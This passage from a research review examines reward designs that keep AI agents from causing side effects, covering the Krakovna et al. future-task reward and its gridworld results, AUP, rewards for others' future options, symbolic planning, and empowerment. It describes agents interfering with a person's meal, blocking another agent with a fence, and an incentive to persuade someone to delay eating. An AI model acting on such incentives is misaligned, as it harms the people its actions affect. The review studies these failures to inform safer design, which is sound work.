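With the network, the agent with a baseline still avoids most of the damage, but it does worse as the boards get larger. It breaks the vase in 12 per cent of episodes and traps the box in 22 per cent. It traps an average of 0.53 of the two boxes in Soko-coin-2 (27 per cent) and 1.04 of the three in Soko-coin-3 (35 per cent). Krakovna and colleagues described this as showing "some promise for scaling up". The trend across the four boards is less encouraging, because the network is needed for boards that are too large for the exact method.

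The average of 0.12 for Vase probably means that about one trained agent in eight breaks the vase every time, rather than that every agent breaks it about once in eight episodes. With 50 seeds, 0.12 corresponds to 6 runs, 0.22 in Box to 11, and 0.64 in Sushi without a baseline to 32. If each run showed the bad behaviour either always or never, the standard errors would be 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, which match the ± figures in the table. Such all-or-nothing behaviour would make sense in a deterministic world where the agent no longer explores, because it would repeat the same route each time.

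Krakovna and colleagues don't say what the ± figures stand for, so this is only an inference. If it is correct, a designer who trained a single agent for Vase would have roughly a one in eight chance of getting one that always breaks the vase. A few test episodes would reveal the problem. Interference in Sushi with a baseline doesn't fit this all-or-nothing pattern. If it did, an average of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.03, not 0.01, so many of the agents probably took the dish occasionally.

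With a high weight, the network's errors have a larger effect on the reward. When the agent finishes its task, the auxiliary reward is $\beta$ times the estimated average value of the future tasks. At $\beta = 100$, an error of 0.01 in that average changes the reward by 1, as much as the agent earns for reaching its goal. The rule of choosing the highest workable weight may therefore increase both the protection against side effects and the effect of the network's errors.

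Learning the auxiliary reward during training may be another cause of the variation in the results. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the extra variance would make training more difficult. Krakovna and colleagues replied that the changing reward probably does make training less stable, and may explain some of the variation. They had tried freezing the auxiliary reward after an initial period of exploration, but this didn't reduce the variance.

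The network's errors also make the agent without a baseline look better than it is. It interferes with the sushi in 64 per cent of episodes, compared with 100 per cent for the exact agent. Both have the same kind of incentive to take the dish, and the lower figure probably means only that some networks failed to learn the value of saving it.

The last two columns of the table are identical in every row except Sushi, including the ± figures. The paper doesn't explain why. In worlds where nothing moves by itself, a baseline changes the reward only slightly, through the distances involved, because the agent can't reach anything that the reference agent, still in the starting state, couldn't also reach eventually. Even so, separate sets of runs with 50 random seeds would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places in four worlds. Most likely, both columns report the same runs, in which case the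 table contains no separate evidence on how an approximate agent with a baseline handles side effects.

### What the worlds leave untested

The reversibility reward succeeds in Sushi only because of how the board is designed. Krakovna explained on AXRP that the agent can't restore the starting state even by saving the dish, because it can't put the dish back at the beginning of the belt with everything else in place. The reward is therefore 0 whatever the agent does, and the agent behaves as if it had no auxiliary reward. Its score of 0 in Sushi is not evidence that the reversibility reward avoids the incentive to interfere. Krakovna said that toy environments are sometimes too simple, or don't entirely capture the concept they are meant to test.

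The table omits relative reachability and AUP, so it provides no evidence for preferring the future-task reward to either of them. The best available comparison is with Krakovna and colleagues' earlier paper, which used the same Box puzzle and the older version of Sushi. In Box, the reachability and attainable-utility penalties both achieved near-optimal performance with every baseline. In Sushi, they did so with either inaction baseline and interfered only with the starting state as the baseline. The older methods thus pass both tests the papers share, but they had an advantage because their penalty weight was chosen using the hidden performance score. Neither paper tested them on Soko-coin.

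None of the gridworlds tests side effects and interference together. Sushi has a person whose meal the agent can disturb, but nothing the agent might break on its way to the goal. The other worlds have fragile or movable objects but no people. A harder test would put a vase and a hungry person in the same room, because a weight on the future-task reward high enough to protect the vase could also increase any remaining incentive to interfere.

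All the worlds are also deterministic, so the experiments cover only conditions where the proof rules out interference. None includes a person who may or may not walk in, a door the agent should close behind it, or an off switch like the one in the 2018 experiments.

The agent loses little reward by avoiding damage on any of these boards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of three steps reduces the reward by about 3 per cent. The results don't show what an agent would do if sparing the vase took ten times as long, or if the only safe route earned much less reward.

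Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers commented on how simple the worlds were. One asked whether gridworlds were usual in this kind of research and complained that the paper dismissed the reversibility reward because of one simple negative result. The published table has three such failures, in Box and both versions of Soko-coin, though all three come from the same flaw. The other reviewer found it hard to tell whether the method would work in more complex environments, but considered this a minor point because the paper's main contribution was its conceptual analysis.

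In their reply, Krakovna and colleagues cited three earlier papers to show that gridworlds were common in the field, and agreed that testing in more complex environments was important future work. This common use explains why they chose gridworlds, but it doesn't make their results apply more widely.

### Later and larger tests

A limited search of research papers, including those from 2025 and 2026, found no replication of these 2020 results and no test of the future-task reward in a larger environment. In the closest follow-up, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a related reward in another gridworld, modelled on the game Minecraft, where agents share tools and the only key to a factory.

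More recent work has mostly built on related methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes the average loss across several imagined situations, measured against doing nothing for one step. Overman and Bayati started from AUP, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* discusses the future-task reward only as related work.

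The nearest evidence on a larger scale is for AUP. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, where levels have billions of states and some contain random events. On the task with random events, the AUP agent earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. But on another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

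## Which future tasks count, and whose

Treating every state as a possible goal is easy on a small board, but in a home or a museum someone has to decide which future tasks to include. Krakovna and colleagues say their method replaces the complex problem of defining side effects with the simpler one of defining possible future tasks. This claim depends on three assumptions: that reaching a goal state can stand for any future task, that complex tasks break down into these simple ones, and that every goal state can have the same weight.

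### Goals that are complete states

In the paper's example of two vases, an agent that can do a task with each vase can also do a task with both, because using one doesn't use up the other. But suppose a kitchen has two eggs, and a cake and an omelette need one each. An agent that drops an egg can still make the cake or the omelette, but not both. If the designer had listed making the cake and making the omelette only as separate tasks, the agent would lose nothing by dropping an egg.

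The method avoids this mistake because each of its goals is a complete state of the environment. A kitchen with both a cake and an omelette on the table is a separate goal, so losing the ability to reach that state counts. Including every state as a goal therefore serves the purpose that breaking tasks down was meant to serve.

But people rarely ask for a complete state. Someone who wants flowers in a vase doesn't care where the chairs are, and may not care which vase the agent uses. Many states would satisfy the request, and the agent only has to reach the nearest. Averaging over single states can give a very different result from averaging over requests like this. Suppose a cupboard holds ten glasses, nobody can mend a broken one, and people only ever need one glass at a time. Only the tenth breakage matters to them. With equal weights on every combination, as in the earlier kitchen with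 ten fragile things, the first breakage removes half the original future value and the tenth only about 0.001 of it.

Other requests, such as watering the plants every day, aren't about reaching a state. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paper's proof still held for more complex rewards. Krakovna and colleagues replied that their formula for the value of a future task applies only to goal states and that the general version is much messier, but they didn't consider this a significant limitation.

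The restriction does little harm as long as the agent can undo what it does. In a deterministic environment, an agent that can get back to an earlier state in $k$ steps keeps at least a fraction $\gamma^k$ of that state's value for any task without negative rewards, because it can return and continue from there. This guarantee no longer holds after an irreversible action, and then the choice of future tasks matters.

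### A museum full of statues

The same reviewer imagined a robot walking through a museum. The robot would need a future task for each statue to learn to avoid them all, and the reviewer thought the reversibility reward would cover unknown effects like these more easily. Krakovna and colleagues repeated their argument that returning to the starting state is already one of the future tasks.

A stronger answer is that each goal describes the whole museum, so a single goal in which every statue is standing protects all of them. If there are 30 statues, each either standing or broken, there are about a billion possible combinations. In a random sample of 100 combinations used as goals, any particular statue is standing in about 50, so knocking it over rules out about half the sample. But each further breakage rules out about half of the goals that are left. After seven breakages, less than one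 goal remains on average, so breaking more statues rules out almost nothing further.

In the experiments with a neural network, though, the goals came from a store of 100 states that the agent had encountered, and states it visited often were more likely to be in the store. If half the agent's steps led to states outside the store, a state it visited on 5 per cent of its steps would be in the store about 91 per cent of the time, while a state it visited once in 10,000 steps would be there about 2 per cent of the time.

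The agent visits the starting state in every episode, so that state would usually be in the store, and the reply to the reviewer mostly holds. The greater risk is that the stored goals lack variety. A careful robot spends its time in states where every statue is standing. If all 100 stored goals are like that, breaking one statue makes all of them unreachable, and the robot then has no reason to avoid breaking the other 29. The reversibility reward has the same defect. Random exploration early in training helps, because the agent breaks things and some of the damaged states enter the store, but a museum would not let a robot explore this way.

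### Why equal weights are not neutral

Giving every state the same weight still involves a judgement about what matters, because the number of states depends on how the designer describes the environment. Here are three descriptions of the same vase, again without discounting.

| What the description records | Share of goals lost when the vase breaks |
|---|---|
| Intact or broken | 1/2 |
| Nine places for an intact vase, or broken | 9/10 |
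| Intact, or 99 arrangements of movable shards | 1/100 |

In the last case, the agent can still push the shards into any of the 99 arrangements, so it loses only one goal. If the description omits the vase, the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

Equal weights also don't reflect what people want. Pulling up a flower and pulling up a weed may rule out the same number of goals. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is special in some way. She was unsure about the example, but she agreed with Rohin Shah that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

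She suggested two ways to bring those values in. One is to describe states using features that are as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the features should include colour, but they can leave out the positions of molecules. She hoped a household assistant would learn such features from the tasks people gave it, and that combinations of them could then serve as the future goals. She had not tried to implement this.

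The other way is to give more weight to future tasks that are more likely or more important to people. Krakovna thought good features might make this unnecessary, though she wasn't sure. The example of the flower and the weed suggests that weights would still be needed. A coarse description could treat the 99 arrangements of shards as one, because nobody cares about the difference between them, but it would have to include both plants, so only the weights could make the flower matter more than the weed.

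The 2020 paper leaves learning the distribution $F$ from human feedback to future work. In the comments on her LessWrong post, Vika suggested that an agent might learn much of what it needs by observing how people have arranged the world. Commenter Koen Holtman was doubtful. He described a machine that has to drive over one person, a number of pigeons or a number of cats, and questioned whether adjusting a few constants in a measure of lost options could reproduce how people value those lives. Vika replied that she wanted to use as little of this kind of information as possible, but that using none was unlikely to work.

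If an agent has to learn people's preferences anyway, it may not need a separate reward for avoiding side effects. Krakovna raised this objection herself on AXRP and tentatively answered that a separate term for low impact could make the whole reward easier to interpret.

Future tasks are only partly easier to define than side effects. Weighting all future tasks equally gives some protection to everything in the description of the environment, whereas a list of forbidden effects doesn't protect a vase that the designer forgot to list. A gridworld program already contains a complete description, but for a house the designer has to choose one, which means deciding which differences matter. That decision is much of what made side effects hard to define.

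### Whose abilities the reward protects

The value $V_i^*(s)$ measures what the agent could do from state $s$. But people also do things for themselves, and their abilities may differ from the agent's. Suppose a strong robot pushes a wardrobe in front of a door and can push it back in one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's future tasks that need a clear doorway keep 90 per cent of their value. A person who can't move the wardrobe can't do those tasks.

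Alex Turner, commenting on Vika's post, gave an extreme example for AUP, which preserves the agent's ability to collect various auxiliary rewards. He wrote that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculations of what it could attain.

The future-task reward can protect a distant vase if the description of states includes it, but the protection is weak if the agent can't use the vase. Suppose the vase can stand in ten places or be broken, which gives eleven goals. A robot that can carry the vase loses ten of them by breaking it. A robot that can break the vase but not move it loses only one, because it could reach only two goals, the vase in its present place and the vase broken. The owner, who could have put the vase in any of the ten places, loses ten goals whichever robot breaks it.

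*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes the same criticism of both methods, that the futures they protect are the agent's own options.

### Rewarding what others can do

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues changed whose future counts. Their acting agent receives its ordinary reward $r_1$, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_1$, at every step. When it reaches a terminal state $s'$, it also receives

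$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each $V$ is a possible value function, giving the total future reward another agent can expect after the acting agent finishes. $P(V)$ is its probability, and $\alpha_2$ sets the weight the acting agent gives to others' future reward. If $\gamma = 1$ and every $V$ is the acting agent's own optimal value function for a goal-reaching task, the formula reduces to the basic future-task reward, with $P$ in place of $F$ and $\alpha_2$ in place of $\beta$.

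They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where each step reduces the agent's reward by 1. For comparison, they trained another agent to consider the same future tasks as if it were going to do them itself. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many extra steps the acting agent took, and the second is how many extra steps the next agent then needed for its own task.

| Situation | No auxiliary reward | Acting agent's own abilities | Next agent's abilities |
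|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent has to close the fridge so that the remaining food doesn't spoil. Either kind of auxiliary reward is enough, because both agents need the food in the same way. In Peanut, the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. An agent that considers only its own abilities just cleans it, which takes one. In Salt, a tall agent may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to reach it. In Cookies, the acting agent turns on the oven for the next agent and saves it two steps. This goes beyond avoiding side effects, and a comparison with the starting state or a reference agent would remove the credit for it.

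The results show that considering only one's own abilities can cause harm, but in these kitchens the acting agent knew exactly what the next agent would want and could do. A method meant for unknown future tasks can't rely on such knowledge. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier workshop paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (2021), that they had not addressed how to obtain, represent or compute with a realistic distribution over other agents' value functions.

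Even when the value functions are known, someone has to decide how to combine them. In another test, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had six agents take turns playing with a doll, each entering and leaving through its own door. The first agent left the doll near the majority when its reward averaged over the agents. When the reward depended only on the worst-off agent, the first agent put the doll where the furthest agent had the shortest distance to travel. When the reward ignored improvements on the starting state, the first agent left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others. An agent that considered only its own abilities left the doll by its own door.

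Giving each agent a separate coefficient can also lead the acting agent to protect one agent at another's expense. In one gridworld, the shortest way to the exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent walked through the garden when its coefficient for agent 2 was 0 and around it when the coefficient was 1. At 10, the loss of 20 counted as 200, and the acting agent built a fence for a penalty of 50. The fence forced agent 3 to take a longer route. Under the 2020 paper's definition, an agent with no task of its own would be interfering if it built this fence instead of doing nothing.

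Caring more about other agents doesn't always help the group. In the Minecraft-like world with a single factory key, an agent with a caring coefficient of $\alpha_2 = 0$ left without returning the key, so the next agent couldn't make its box. A small positive coefficient was enough to make the first agent return the key, with little or no loss to itself. With a high coefficient, it also carried materials to the factory for the next agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

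Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents may have rewards on very different scales. If one person's rewards are ten times as large as another's, that person counts ten times as much unless the coefficients correct for it. The right correction is hard to determine, and they call this a classic philosophical problem. The future-task reward avoids this problem by giving every task a maximum value of 1, but then a trivial task counts as much as an important one of the same probability.

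### Side effects in symbolic planning

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), also considered other agents, but in symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes certain facts true. A state is a set of facts, and a goal needs to include only some of them. For example, the goal "there are flowers in the vase" includes no facts about the chairs.

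They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is any changed fact that the goal didn't ask for.
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent can no longer achieve a goal that it could have achieved at the start.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching its goal no longer works, even if some other way does.

For goal side effects, the designer supplies a set $H$ of pairs, each consisting of a goal $G$ and an agent $i$ that might pursue it. The score of a plan is

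$$\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\;\mathbf{1}\left[\,i \text{ can no longer achieve } G\,\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If each weight $w(G,i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ will act next with goal $G$, minimising the score gives the next agent the best chance of still being able to achieve its goal. But the weights can also express importance. A designer may want to preserve people's freedom to choose a goal even if nobody expects them to choose it, which a distribution based only on likely tasks would miss.

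The program finds the best plan by turning the problem into a single planning task with costs. After the acting agent reaches its goal, the program saves a copy of the state. It then lets each agent in $H$ try to reach its goal from that copy, and adds the weight as a cost whenever an agent fails.

How much an agent changes is a poor guide to what others lose. In one test, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and can clean up to three squares. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, but neither can cross the oil. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts unnecessarily and blocked all three animal goals. Minimising changed facts reduced the 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while minimising goal side effects blocked only one. In a floor-painting problem, minimising changed facts reduced them from six to two but blocked a goal that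 the ordinary plan had left achievable.

In the other eleven problems, plans that minimised goal side effects blocked no goals, though the ordinary plans had blocked goals in only four of them. Planning this way took 14 to 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary plans. Klassen and colleagues note that their method considers only goals that someone pursues immediately after the plan, and that protecting the goals in $H$ could disrupt goals outside it.

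In both this method and the reward for others' future returns, other people act only after the agent has finished. Neither therefore includes the person who is eating their food during the task, even though that person is the reason the reference agent was needed.

People also need to know what they can do. If a robot moves the salt to a lower shelf, a short person can reach it more easily but may not know where to look. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended an existing method to avoid some effects on what other agents know or believe, but they consider the wider problem unsolved.

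### Preserving people's options

Some recent work rewards an agent for what people are able to do, without first specifying their goals. It often uses empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence the future state. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment to train language-model assistants so that they don't have to infer what the user wants. Empowerment doesn't require choosing a distribution of future tasks, but it still depends on how states are described. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warned that features people have no interest in controlling might influence such a measure.

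*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) extends the idea from individuals to whole populations. Its objective adds up people's power across individuals and over time, taking into account what people know about the agent's actions. It is meant to discourage irreversible changes and make the agent accept correction. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes the same approach and adds fairness between people to the objective. Both therefore require a judgement about how to weigh one person's power against another's.

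Helping one person can reduce what another can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures this by comparing a bystander's empowerment with and without the assistant. For example, if the bystander's four possible actions would lead to four different states without the assistant, the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same state once the assistant is helping someone else, the bystander has none. This comparison again requires a baseline, here a world without assistance.

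Rewarding an agent for people's options also changes its incentive to interfere. A person with food on their plate can eat it or save it, which is 1 bit of empowerment if we count only this choice, and once they have eaten it they have 0 bits. An agent preserving its own options might take the food away, but an agent rewarded for the person's empowerment has no reason to, because that would also reduce their empowerment to 0. However, the reward ends when the food is eaten, so the agent would still gain by persuading the person to delay their meal.
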